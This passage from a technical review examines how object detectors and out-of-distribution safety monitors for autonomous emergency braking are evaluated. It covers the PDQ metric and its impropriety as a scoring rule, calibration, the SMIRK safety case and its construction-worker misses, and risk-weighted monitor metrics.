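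The same data do not provide an hourly rate. The ISSU clips average 8.5 seconds and total about 15 minutes, and each begins and ends with an unknown object in view. Chan and colleagues placed the obstacles in RoadObstacle21 themselves, so the images don't show how often a car meets one. Maximized entropy produced 158 false segments in those 327 images at τ = 0.5. At ten frames a second, that would be about 17,000 an hour, but the images deliberately include difficult road surfaces, so ordinary driving could produce far fewer.

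The mix of driving conditions matters as much as the number of hours driven. The maximized entropy method had a mean F1 of 88.7% on gravel, 30.6% on wet roads reflecting the sun and 12.1% on asphalt at night. The main RoadObstacle21 results leave out the night images. Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark cannot certify a system as fit for real-world deployment. To use its scores in a safety case, an engineer would at least need to know how many hours the car spends in each condition and how many obstacles it meets there.

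## Probability-based detection quality (PDQ)

The pixel and component metrics count a detection as right or wrong once its score passes a threshold, but a car's planning software could also use the uncertainty in an object's position. If the detector reports that a pedestrian could be on the kerb or already in the road, the planner can leave more room, provided the stated uncertainty is accurate. *Calibrating Uncertainties in Object Localization Task* (2018) describes a detector whose 95% confidence interval places a pedestrian on the sidewalk when the interval's true confidence level is 50%, so the car may make a hazardous move.

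Hall, Dayoub and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Object Detection*, proposed a score for object detectors that state such uncertainty, called probability-based detection quality (PDQ).

### What a probabilistic object detector outputs

Where an ordinary object detector gives each box fixed edges and one confidence, a probabilistic one gives it two kinds of distribution:

- a probability for every known class, such as 0.9 for person and 0.1 for cyclist;
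- a normal distribution for the position of the box's top-left corner, and another for its bottom-right corner.

The corner distributions give every pixel a probability of lying inside the box. This is the probability that the top-left corner is above and to the left of the pixel and the bottom-right corner is below and to the right. It is near 1 in the middle of the box and falls gradually towards the edges.

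Monte Carlo dropout is one way to obtain these distributions. It runs the same image through the network several times, randomly switching off different units each time, and uses the spread of the resulting boxes as the uncertainty. *Benchmarking Sampling-based Probabilistic Object Detectors* (Miller, Sunderhauf and colleagues, 2019) found that deep ensembles, which combine several separately trained networks, perform better.

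Mean average precision (mAP) does not evaluate a detector's spatial or label uncertainty. Its overlap test ignores how certain the detector was about a box's edges, and it uses confidences only to rank boxes, so halving all of them would not change the result. Hall and colleagues show a box that covers only 16% of an aeroplane's pixels but passes the usual overlap threshold of 0.5, because most of the aeroplane's ground-truth box is background.

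### Computing PDQ

PDQ compares the detections in each image with the labelled objects in five steps.

1. Label quality, Q_L, is the probability that the detection gives to the object's true class, even if another class has a higher one.
2. Spatial quality, Q_S, measures how well the pixel probabilities fit the object. Let S be the set of the object's pixels, V the set of pixels that the detection covers outside the object's true bounding box, and P(x) the probability for pixel x. The foreground loss is L_FG = −(1/|S|) Σ ln P(x), summed over S. The background loss is L_BG = −(1/|S|) Σ ln(1 − P(x)), summed over V. Spatial quality is exp(−(L_FG + L_BG)).
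3. The quality of a pair is the geometric mean, q = √(Q_S × Q_L), which is zero if either part is zero.
4. A matching algorithm pairs detections with objects so that the total quality is as high as possible. Each detection gets at most one object and each object at most one detection.
5. The score is PDQ = Σq / (TP + FP + FN). TP is the number of pairs with a quality above zero, FP the number of unmatched detections and FN the number of unmatched objects.

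Background pixels inside the true bounding box, such as the road visible between a pedestrian's legs, do not affect the score, because a rectangular box around the object cannot exclude them.

Suppose a street scene contains a pedestrian, a parked car and a cyclist, and the detector returns detections on the pedestrian, the car and an empty patch of road. The pedestrian fills a box 10 pixels wide and 20 high, but the detected box is one pixel too far to the right. Because the side edges are uncertain, the detector gives a probability of 0.5 to the column of 20 pixels missed on the left and to the extra column on the right. It gives every other pixel the correct probability, 1 on the pedestrian and 0 elsewhere. The foreground and background losses are then each (20/200) × ln 2 = 0.069, and spatial quality is exp(−0.139) = 0.87. For the car, the detector gives 0.95 to every pixel and nothing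 to the background, but gives the correct class a probability of only 0.6.

| Object | Spatial quality | Label quality | Pair quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Parked car | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Cyclist | no match | no match | 0 |

The qualities add up to 1.64. There are two matched pairs, one false detection and one miss, so PDQ is 1.64/4 = 0.41.

An ordinary detector with the same misplaced box would report no uncertainty about its edges. Hall and colleagues assign a probability of 1 − 10⁻¹⁴ to pixels inside such a box and 10⁻¹⁴ to those outside. The pedestrian's pair quality then falls from 0.89 to 0.04 and PDQ from 0.41 to 0.20, although the box still overlaps the pedestrian by 82%. This penalty depends on the constant 10⁻¹⁴. With 10⁻⁶ instead, the pair quality would be 0.24.

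### Probabilistic and ordinary detectors compared

Hall and colleagues first checked PDQ on simulated detectors whose corner errors had a known variance. PDQ was highest when the reported variance equalled the true variance. They then tested real detectors on 5,000 MS-COCO images, dropping detections with a confidence below 0.5. Two of the detectors, SSD and Faster R-CNN, had both an ordinary and a probabilistic version. The probabilistic Faster R-CNN uses the spread of the overlapping boxes that an ordinary detector discards as duplicates as its uncertainty.

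| Object detector | mAP | PDQ | Spatial quality | False detections | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, ordinary | 15.0% | 3.9% | 9.7% | 4,746 | 27,782 |
| SSD, probabilistic | 15.8% | 12.8% | 39.9% | 2,165 | 26,271 |
| Faster R-CNN, ordinary | 37.4% | 11.9% | 17.6% | 20,444 | 12,258 |
| Faster R-CNN, probabilistic | 35.5% | 28.4% | 45.0% | 10,016 | 13,347 |

The two versions of each detector have similar mAP, but the probabilistic version has two to three times the PDQ. Much of the gain comes from spatial quality, so it depends partly on the constant used for ordinary boxes. The probabilistic Faster R-CNN missed 1,089 more objects than the ordinary one, so a large rise in PDQ does not imply fewer misses.

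PDQ also scores how well a detector labels objects separately from how well it locates them. YOLOv3, an ordinary detector, had the highest label quality of the detectors tested, 95.8%, and the lowest spatial quality, 6.2%.

### The 2019 challenge

*The Probabilistic Object Detection Challenge* (Skinner, Hall and colleagues, 2019) introduced a competition that ranked entries by PDQ. The test data were simulated videos from a robot's viewpoint, by day and by night and at three camera heights. The organisers supplied no training images and excluded objects less than 10 pixels wide or high, or with fewer than 100 pixels in total.

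The Robotic Vision Challenge (2019) published detailed results for the top four teams, with PDQ multiplied by 100. The last two columns below are calculated from its counts of matches, false detections and misses.

| Place | PDQ | Spatial quality | Label quality | Objects missed | Detections without a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6 | 0.454 | 1.000 | 48% | 43% |
| 2 | 21.4 | 0.503 | 0.999 | 58% | 42% |
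| 3 | 20.0 | 0.497 | 1.000 | 60% | 44% |
| 4 | 14.7 | 0.479 | 0.853 | 70% | 36% |

The near-perfect label qualities are less impressive than they look because of how the teams produced them. *AugPOD*, the winning entry by Wang, Cheng and colleagues, raised every class probability above 0.3 to 1.0. A detection with the wrong class then has a label quality of zero and drops out of the matches, so the average over the remaining matches has to be 1.000. The winning system therefore gave every detection a class probability of 1.0, although 43% of them matched no object.

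The final entry's spatial uncertainty was just as uniform, with the same variance for every corner of every box. Wang and colleagues had found that Monte Carlo dropout gave a PDQ of 15.4 on the validation images, compared with 14.8 for a fixed variance and 8.4 for none, but they ran out of time to use dropout in the final entry.

The fourth team, whose class probabilities were less extreme, lost mainly because it missed more objects. Even with a label quality of 1.000 on all its matches, it would still have lost, with a score of at most 17.6.

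### What the Mask R-CNN entry gained

Ammirato and Berg (2019), in *A Mask-RCNN Baseline for Probabilistic Object Detection*, explain how their second-placed entry raised PDQ. They started from Mask R-CNN, an ordinary object detector. Training it on more varied images raised its mAP on one validation scene from 12.1 to 14.1 but lowered its PDQ from 7.2 to 5.7, mainly because it produced more false detections. They then changed only the detector's output:

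- They dropped detections with a score below 0.5 and set the remaining scores to 1.0. With no spatial uncertainty, PDQ was 6.5.
- They gave the corners a variance proportional to the size of the box, which raised PDQ to 16.4.
- They shrank every box by 10% in width and height, which raised PDQ to 18.1. Shrinking by 20% lowered it to 14.7.

The second change accounts for most of the gain, and part of that gain is a real improvement. Boxes from an ordinary detector are rarely exact, so a planner that allows for a typical error is better off than one that treats every edge as correct. But the allowance depends only on the size of the box. A pedestrian in clear view and one half hidden by a van get the same stated uncertainty if their boxes are the same size.

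Setting the scores to 1.0 prevents the planner from distinguishing a detection that the network scored 0.51 from one it scored 0.99. Ammirato and Berg acknowledge that this seems contrary to the spirit of PDQ, but it raises the PDQ score because label quality counts only for matched objects. Suppose the detector is 60% sure that a shape is a pedestrian and 40% sure that nothing is there. If there is a pedestrian, reporting a probability of 1.0 gives a higher score than reporting 0.6, and if there isn't, the false detection lowers the score by the same amount either way. Part of the cause is PDQ's output format, which has class probabilities but no separate probability that an object exists.

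Deliberately reporting boxes that are slightly too small raises PDQ for a similar reason. With a large variance, such a box still covers the object's edges but puts less probability on the background.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a number to a stated probability distribution once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. The Brier score is a proper rule for class probabilities. For two classes, it is the squared difference between the probability stated for one class and the outcome, which is 1 if that class occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

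Skinner and colleagues write that PDQ is highest when the stated uncertainty is calibrated. A simulation by Hall and colleagues supports this for box corners, but every detection in it gave the correct class a probability of 1.0. The result is different when the classes are uncertain. Suppose a detector draws perfect boxes around 100 objects, 70 pedestrians and 30 cyclists, but cannot tell the two classes apart. The calibrated probability of "pedestrian" is then 0.70 for each object.

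| Stated probability of "pedestrian" | PDQ (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.750 | 0.21 |
| 0.84 | 0.762 | 0.23 |
| 1.00 | 0.538 | 0.30 |

Reporting an overstated probability of 0.84 improves PDQ but worsens the Brier score, so PDQ is not a proper scoring rule. Harakeh and Waslander (2021) also proved this with an example of three boxes in *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors*, and warned that developers can exploit this flaw.

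They propose sorting detections by type of error first and then applying proper rules to each type, with the Brier score for classes and the energy score for boxes. The energy score is

E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖,

where y is the true box, X and X′ are two independent random draws from the stated distribution, and E is the average over such draws. Lower is better. The first term penalises distance from the truth. The second compensates for stated spread, so a wide distribution isn't penalised twice. For a single edge that is 10 pixels out of place, a detector that claims certainty scores 10, and one that states a standard deviation of 10 pixels scores 6.0. If the edge is exactly right, the certain detector scores 0 and the other 2.3.

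Harakeh and Waslander also used the energy score to train detectors. Training with the negative log-likelihood, a common alternative, can lead a detector to predict wide distributions whether or not its boxes are accurate. The energy score produced narrower and better calibrated distributions.

For a safety case, the main gap in their method is that it leaves out missed objects. *Object Detection as Probabilistic Set Prediction* (2022) also objects that the method assigns detections to objects by fixed overlap rules that ignore the box's predicted uncertainty, so the evaluation as a whole is not a proper scoring rule even though its parts are. It proposes that a detector output one distribution f over all possible sets of objects in the image, scored by −ln f(Y), where Y is the true set. This rule is proper and needs no separate matching step. It also covers missed objects, because the loss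 is large when an object is present but the detector gave its existence little probability.

### Calibration of detectors

Proper scores combine calibration and sharpness, which *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Harakeh and colleagues, 2020) describes separately. A detector is calibrated if events it gives a probability of 0.8 happen about 80% of the time, and sharp if its distributions are narrow. A detector that uses the same variance for every box can be roughly calibrated on average, but its distributions can't be narrow for easy boxes and wide for hard ones.

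Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the first property. It groups predictions by stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the observed frequency, weighted by group size. The winning system in the 2019 challenge had the best PDQ but was very poorly calibrated. It gave every detection a probability of 1.0, and 57% of them matched an object, so its ECE was 0.43 if a match counts as correct.

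Methods for correcting a classifier's probabilities don't carry over fully to object detectors. Kuppers (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, points out that the right correction may depend on the box as well as the score. A score of 0.8 might be accurate for large boxes in the middle of the image but too high for small ones at the edge. Munir (2023), in *Bridging Precision and Confidence*, notes that such corrections also require a separate set of labelled images, which many applications lack, and proposes improving calibration during training instead. Oksuz (2023), in *Towards Building Self Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification*, introduces a version of ECE that requires a detector's confidence to reflect both the class and the accuracy of the box. The paper also derives an uncertainty for the whole image, so that the detector can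 reject a scene entirely.

Researchers still use PDQ alongside these measures. In *Stochastic-YOLO*, Azevedo, de Jong and colleagues (2020) used it to compare detectors on images with simulated fog, snow and other corruptions. Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025) used it to check a monitoring score that requires no labels. The score measures how consistent a detector's boxes are across altered copies of the same image, and it agreed with PDQ in over 90% of comparisons. Like the box-level OOD metrics, however, the score cannot reveal objects that never get a box.

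### PDQ and the safety case

PDQ has a clear advantage over mAP for a safety case because it scores everything the detector submits. When Hall and colleagues lowered the ordinary Faster R-CNN's confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.05, its false detections rose from 20,444 to 130,009. Its mAP still improved from 37.4% to 39.0%, while its PDQ fell from 11.9% to 4.4%. PDQ measures the detector at the threshold it would use on the road, without using the test labels to search for a better one.

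The developer can still search for the threshold that maximises PDQ, but that threshold may not be the safest. Lowering the threshold reduced the number of objects Faster R-CNN missed from 12,258 to 6,859 but added over 100,000 false detections. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how the car responds to false detections.

PDQ's formula fixes how many false detections offset finding one more object. Finding the object adds its quality q to the numerator, and each false detection adds one to the denominator, so in a large test the number is about q/PDQ. Ammirato and Berg's detector had an average quality of 0.61 and a PDQ of 0.158 at a threshold of 0.5, a ratio of almost four. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 removed 3,537 false detections and lost 637 objects, or between five and six false detections per lost object, so PDQ rose. Raising it to 0.6 removed another 887 and lost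 another 398, or about two per lost object, so PDQ fell. A detector with a quality of 0.6 and a PDQ of 0.54 would have a ratio of only 1.1. But doing better on other objects doesn't make overlooking a pedestrian less harmful relative to braking needlessly.

PDQ also ignores how confident a false detection was. This matters for the unknown objects that open-set metrics count, since PDQ treats any detection of them as false. A detection that labels a dog as a person with a probability of 0.99 lowers the score as much as one that spreads its probability over ten classes. Skinner and colleagues cite unknown objects as a reason to want reliable uncertainty estimates, but PDQ does not reward a detector for being uncertain about them.

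Feng and colleagues add that PDQ scores detections only in the two-dimensional image, whereas a car brakes according to distance. Suppose a car uses the camera from Lost and Found to estimate its distance to a 1.7-metre pedestrian from the pedestrian's height in the image. A two-pixel error in that height shifts the estimate by about 20 centimetres at 20 metres, but about five metres at 100 metres. The challenge's 100-pixel limit would also exclude some distant obstacles, such as the 30-centimetre box at 100 metres.

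PDQ gives every miss the same weight among the objects it counts. If a scene has ten objects and the detector matches nine with a quality of 0.6 and makes no false detections, PDQ is 9 × 0.6 / 10 = 0.54, whether the tenth object is a pedestrian just ahead or a parked car in the distance. Better boxes can also offset a second miss, since eight matches with a quality of 0.675 give the same score. The list of unmatched objects is more useful to a safety engineer than the score, provided that someone adds each object's distance and its position relative to the car's path.

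## A pedestrian emergency-braking safety case with an out-of-distribution detector

Few complete safety cases for machine-learning components are public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for a simulated car, along with its requirements, design and test results. SMIRK includes an OOD detector, so the test results show how such a detector affects errors that matter for safety.

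SMIRK brakes for pedestrians on country roads. Its operational design domain is deliberately limited to a single-lane road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even for this small domain, the safety case needed 34 separate pieces of documentation and evidence. It follows AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe.

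### From hazards to requirements

The developers identified two hazards and rated how severe each one is and how well the driver can control it.

| Hazard | Severity | Driver's control |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian: SMIRK fails to brake | Very high | High, because the driver can brake |
| Ghost braking: SMIRK brakes for something else, such as a traffic cone | High | Very low, because the driver cannot counteract it |

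The top-level requirement that SMIRK brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent covers both hazards. The developers split it into two requirements for the perception software. The software must recognise pedestrians whenever the radar estimates a time to collision below four seconds, and it must reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. The OOD detector is meant to meet the second.

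Six numerical requirements follow, all for objects less than four seconds from a collision:

| Quantity | Requirement | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified | At least 93% | Within 80 m |
| Pedestrians missed | At most 7% | Within 50 m |
| False detections per image | At most 0.1% | Within 80 m |
| Windows of five consecutive images with no more than one miss | At least 99% | Within 80 m |
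| Error in the pedestrian's position | At most 50 cm | Within 80 m |
| Processing speed | At least 10 images per second | Any |

None of these limits was derived from a tolerable number of accidents. The developers took the 93%, for instance, from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked that it was feasible for SMIRK.

The window requirement comes from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020). It required that a car approaching a crossing miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame in five, because the software that processes the object detector's output ignores changes that last a single frame. The camera took 30 images a second, so five frames covered a sixth of a second. SMIRK processes 10 images a second, so five frames cover half a second, in which a car at 70 km/h travels almost ten metres. The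 SMIRK developers tested the requirement, which Gauerhof and colleagues couldn't do because they lacked the software.

### How the autoencoder rejects detections

SMIRK decides whether to brake in five steps:

1. The radar reports an object less than four seconds from a collision.
2. A YOLOv5 network, the pedestrian detector, looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. If it finds none, SMIRK does not brake.
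3. An autoencoder checks whether the detected object resembles the training data.
4. A set of rules checks that the detection is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not flying.
5. If the detection passes both checks, SMIRK brakes at full power.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. SMIRK's version compresses the image to 1,024 numbers, about 3% of its original size. It learned to do this on the training images, so it should reconstruct similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The OOD score is the mean squared error,

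S(x) = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where xᵢ is a value in the original image, x′ᵢ is the reconstructed value and n is the number of values. SMIRK rejects the detection if S(x) exceeds 0.004.

The developers set the threshold roughly where the number of rejected samples in their validation data equals the number of outliers. At that threshold, the autoencoder wrongly rejects one pedestrian for every outlier it accepts. The rule therefore makes the two errors equally common, regardless of their consequences. It also depends on the available outliers, which were all cylinders.

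Three other design choices affect the results. The autoencoder scores only the detected box, because scores for the whole image barely changed when a small object in it was unfamiliar. SMIRK switches the autoencoder off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it could not reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting that object in all later frames, so one false alarm on a pedestrian can prevent braking for the rest of the approach.

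### Results with and without the autoencoder

The developers tested SMIRK on 139,526 simulated images of two pedestrians, cones and spheres that were absent from training. Engineers who had not worked on the model then ran a verification test on 208,884 images of a businesswoman, a child, a construction worker, cubes and pyramids. A detection counted as correct if the intersection over union of its box and the true box was at least 0.5.

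| Measure | Limit | Internal test, without → with autoencoder | Verification, without → with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified, within 80 m | ≥ 93% | 96.0% → 95.9% | 96.1% → 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | ≤ 7% | 0.28% → 0.31% | 0.18% → 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | ≤ 0.1% | 0.42% → 0.012% | 0.21% → 0.015% |
| Windows with two or more misses, within 80 m | ≤ 3% | 0.21% → 0.24% | 0.13% → 2.3% |

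In the internal test, the pedestrian detector alone made 444 false detections within 80 metres, mostly on cones and spheres, and failed the requirement. The autoencoder rejected every shape. The 13 remaining false detections were badly fitting boxes around real pedestrians, for which braking could still be correct. With the autoencoder, the system also missed 20 more pedestrians than the detector alone.

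The detector mistook cones and spheres for people more than two thirds of the time, although its false-detection rate per image was only 0.42%. Subtracting the results for the two pedestrians from the totals at all distances leaves 1,000 images of cones and spheres, with 688 false detections. The rate per image was low because shapes appeared in only 0.7% of the images. If they had appeared in a tenth of the images, the rate would have been about 7%. The developers had set the detector's confidence threshold to give a rate of 0.1% on their validation data, where the only shapes were cylinders, and that threshold did not keep the rate at 0.1% for cones and spheres.

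### The construction worker

In the verification test, the autoencoder reduced false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23 but raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. The results for each pedestrian show where the additional misses came from:

| Pedestrian | Missed without autoencoder | Missed with autoencoder | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 |
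| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 |
| Businesswoman | 74 | 87 | 13 |

These counts cover all distances, and most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away. But all 2,762 additional misses were within 50 metres, and 92% of them were images of the construction worker.

The training data contained a casually dressed man, a businessman and a woman in business-casual clothes. A construction worker was probably out of distribution for the autoencoder, although the pedestrian detector recognised him in 99.9% of images. Flagging a person unlike those in the training data could count as a success in an ordinary OOD test, but in SMIRK it stops the car from braking for someone who may well be standing in the road. The developers' log of known errors lists distant children, partly hidden pedestrians and objects at close range, but not pedestrians flagged because they differ from those in the training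 data.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the window requirement has two conflicting limits. The written version requires 99% of windows to pass, so at most 1% may fail, while the test tables use a limit of 3%. The verification result of 2.3% meets the 3% limit but not the written one.

The windows also show that misses come in runs. With the autoencoder, SMIRK missed about 2% of the pedestrian images within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, about 0.4% of windows would contain two or more, but the observed share was six times higher.

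However, a window requirement does not measure how long a pedestrian goes undetected. If SMIRK misses one pedestrian for three seconds, or 30 consecutive frames, 32 overlapping windows fail. Eight separate pairs of missed frames also fail 32 windows, but are far less likely to cause a collision. The longest run of misses in each approach would be more informative, as in Salay and colleagues' calculation, where a crash required at least 14 missed frames.

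The developers also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course. SMIRK started braking in all of them, as soon as the time to collision fell below four seconds, and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the other two scenarios, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car had barely slowed when it hit them. Both collisions counted as passes because the test only required SMIRK to start braking. SMIRK never braked in the 13 scenarios with shapes, and it also passed when the developers repeated the scenarios with small random changes. The construction worker appeared in only four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios, too few to rule out the problem in the image data.

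### Which errors the autoencoder can prevent

SMIRK brakes only if the pedestrian detector finds a pedestrian and the autoencoder accepts the detection. Leaving aside the rule check,

P(brake | pedestrian) = P(detected | pedestrian) × P(accepted | detected pedestrian).

The last factor cannot exceed 1, so adding the autoencoder cannot reduce the number of missed pedestrians. A better OOD detector would reject fewer real pedestrians and more shapes, but even a perfect one would not recover the pedestrians that the pedestrian detector itself misses.

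In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), an earlier description of the project, the OOD detector had a different purpose. It was meant to reduce the danger from missed pedestrians by asking the driver to take over when the camera image looked unusual. That could help with an undetected pedestrian if the detector also checked images without detections and the driver had time to react. In the final design, a rejection means that SMIRK does not brake and the driver remains in control.

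The final design makes sense for a driver-assistance system because a driver who is watching the road can respond to a missed pedestrian but can do little about sudden full braking. In a driverless car, the same autoencoder would cause the system to miss a pedestrian who looks unfamiliar, with nobody to intervene.

### From images to hours

SMIRK checks images only after the radar reports an imminent collision, so it checks far fewer than the 36,000 frames in an hour, and a limit of one false detection per 1,000 images would allow far fewer than 36 an hour. The hourly rate of ghost braking is therefore the number of non-pedestrian objects that trigger the radar per hour, multiplied by the probability that SMIRK brakes for such an object. The safety case doesn't estimate either of these for real roads.

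For missed pedestrians, the calculation needs the number of pedestrians on a collision course per hour, the probability that SMIRK fails to brake in time, and the probability that the driver also fails. The test images cannot supply the first number because the developers chose what they show, and about 97% contain a pedestrian. The safety case rates the driver's control as high but does not measure how often drivers would react in time.

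The simulator limits the evidence in other ways. Apart from moving clouds, nothing appears in a scene unless the developers put it there, so the tests contain no animals, blowing plastic bags or unusual shadows. All shapes have the same simple radar signature. Borg and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that the lack of variety particularly weakens the evidence about non-pedestrian objects, which the autoencoder is supposed to reject.

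RISE, the Swedish research institute that maintains the public repository for *SMIRK*, warns there that nobody should use the system in a real vehicle. The safety case covers only the machine-learning component and assumes that the rest of the development complies with ISO 26262.

### Choosing the settings by modelled risk

Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, instead have the car brake if either the object detector or the OOD detector raises an alarm.

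| Object detector | OOD detector | SMIRK | Yuhas and Easwaran's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds an object | No alarm | Brakes | Brakes |
| Finds an object | Alarm | Does not brake | Brakes |
| Finds nothing | No alarm | Does not brake | Does not brake |
| Finds nothing | Alarm | Does not brake (autoencoder does not run) | Brakes |

An OOD alarm can now make up for a perception miss, but every false alarm on an empty road causes needless braking. To weigh these errors, they define risk as

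R = Σ P(Eᵢ) × S(Eᵢ),

where P(Eᵢ) is the probability of a failure and S(Eᵢ) its severity. They give a severity of 3 to failing to brake for a hazard, which can lead to a head-on collision, and 1 to braking without one, which can lead to a collision from behind. Risk is therefore 3 × P(no braking despite a hazard) + P(braking without a hazard).

They tested the design on 50,000 images of city driving from the CARLA simulator, with ten levels of artificial rain. The two lowest, no rain and 10% rain, counted as ID and the other eight as OOD. The object detector, YOLOv7-tiny, and the OOD detector had to share the graphics processor of a small computer, a Jetson Nano, and finish within 250 milliseconds. A detector that missed this deadline could not trigger braking. Larger images made the object detector more accurate but slower, and the OOD detector took up time on the same processor, so adding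 it could cause new failures.

An optimisation program searched for the combination of image sizes, thresholds and OOD detector type that had the lowest risk and used no more processor time than the object detector alone. The best combination used a 160 × 160 pixel image for the object detector, instead of 192 × 192, and a lower confidence threshold. Its OOD detector compresses the image without reconstructing it, because detectors that reconstruct the image, as SMIRK's does, missed too many deadlines.

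Risk fell from 0.634 to 0.210, a relative reduction of 67%. Yuhas and Easwaran report a 42.3% reduction, but that is the absolute difference, 0.423, written as a percentage.

Their formula also allows a rough comparison of SMIRK with and without its autoencoder. The table applies the same 3:1 weights to the counts within 80 metres and treats every false detection as needless braking.

| SMIRK test | Missed pedestrians | False detections | Weighted total |
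|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, without autoencoder | 173 | 444 | 963 |
| Internal, with autoencoder | 193 | 13 | 592 |
| Verification, without autoencoder | 210 | 330 | 960 |
| Verification, with autoencoder | 2,972 | 23 | 8,939 |

The autoencoder reduces the total by 39% in the internal test but makes it nine times larger in the verification test, mainly because of the construction worker. These totals also depend on how many pedestrians and shapes the developers put in the images, and more shapes would favour the autoencoder. The formula leaves out the driver's ability to brake. Including it would lower the weight for missed pedestrians, which would also favour the autoencoder.

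The risk of 0.210 also depends on the test images. Yuhas and Easwaran note that most of this risk comes from needless braking, so the car brakes without a hazard in more than 10% of images. At four decisions a second, that would be over 1,500 needless braking decisions an hour if real driving resembled the dataset. Any visible vehicle or pedestrian counts as a hazard, even if it is not in the car's path. A car that always braked would never miss a hazard, and its risk would equal the share of images without one. If 80% of the images contained a vehicle or pedestrian, that car's risk would be 0.20, slightly lower than the optimised design's.

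Yuhas and Easwaran acknowledge that their estimate is valid only if the test data match the conditions on the road. Their model also assumes that successive images are independent, which they concede would not be true on a real road.

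## Scoring monitors by hazard removed and availability lost

Yuhas and Easwaran added up dangerous misses and needless braking in one risk figure, with a fixed weight for each. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, report the two effects separately, using three metrics that compare a system with and without its monitor. The metrics are easiest to understand when each prediction is simply right or wrong:

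- Safety gain is the share of all test images on which the model is wrong and the monitor rejects its prediction.
- Residual hazard is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor accepts its prediction.
- Availability cost is the share on which the model is right and the monitor rejects its prediction.

Suppose a model is wrong on 200 of 1,000 images, and its monitor rejects 150 of those predictions along with 80 of the 800 correct ones. The safety gain is 0.15, the residual hazard is 0.05 and the availability cost is 0.08. The monitor's recall is the safety gain divided by the share of wrong predictions, 0.15/0.20 = 75%. Its false-alarm rate is the availability cost divided by the share of correct predictions, 0.08/0.80 = 10%. Residual hazard is the same as Traub and colleagues' generalized risk at a fixed threshold.

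Unlike recall, safety gain depends on how many errors the model makes. If a better model made only 100 errors and the monitor still caught 75% of them, the safety gain would fall to 0.075. A low safety gain can therefore mean either a poor monitor or a good model, so a safety case needs the residual hazard.

### From single predictions to future rewards

These proportions treat every error as equally harmful. The general definitions instead use a safety reward and a mission reward, which the system earns at each time step. A collision gives a very low safety reward, for example, and standing still gives a low mission reward. The return after a prediction is the sum of the rewards from the next time step to the end of the run. With S for the safety return and M for the mission return, the metrics are averages over the test inputs:

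- safety gain = S(model with monitor) − S(model alone)
- residual hazard = S(perfect model) − S(model with monitor)
- availability cost = M(model alone) − M(model with monitor)

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the model alone, so their sum should be the same for every monitor tested on the same data.

The simple proportions follow if S is 0 after an accepted error and 1 otherwise, and M is 0 after a rejected correct prediction and 1 otherwise. Recall and the false-alarm rate are therefore special cases that assume all errors do equal harm and alarms do none. In the general version, safety gain can be negative. For example, SMIRK's autoencoder stopped the car from braking for a construction worker, so its safety gain would be negative if the safety reward counted only missed pedestrians.

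### The pedestrian crossing, scored two ways

Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor in the CARLA driving simulator. In the simulation, a car drives down a city street and a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The car uses a YOLOv5 object detector to find pedestrians, and it stops when a detected box overlaps a critical region ahead. The monitor also stops the car if the image has too little contrast or if boxes change implausibly between frames. The test had 53 runs of 220 frames and covered 12 kinds of image fault, such as smoke, sun flare and shifted pixels, most at several strengths.

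| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per frame, by detection errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| By collisions and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor did better on individual frames than over whole runs. The object detector missed an object or reported one that wasn't there in 24.7% of frames. The monitor caught three quarters of those frames and raised false alarms on about 9% of the others. Without the monitor, collisions occurred in 15% of runs, or about eight runs. The monitor prevented only half of these collisions, and it reduced availability, measured by how long the car keeps moving, by 80%.

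Much of the difference in availability loss comes from the simplifying assumption that braking stops the car from one frame to the next and ends the run, so the car earns no mission reward for any later frame. If a false alarm occurs in frame 22 of 220, per-frame scoring counts one lost frame, a loss of 0.005, while scoring by driving time counts all 198 remaining frames, a loss of 0.90. If the car could drive on after 20 frames, the loss would be 0.09. Alarms on frames with real detection errors also stop the car, and per-frame scoring counts them as a safety gain even when the error is harmless, such as a missed pedestrian on the pavement.

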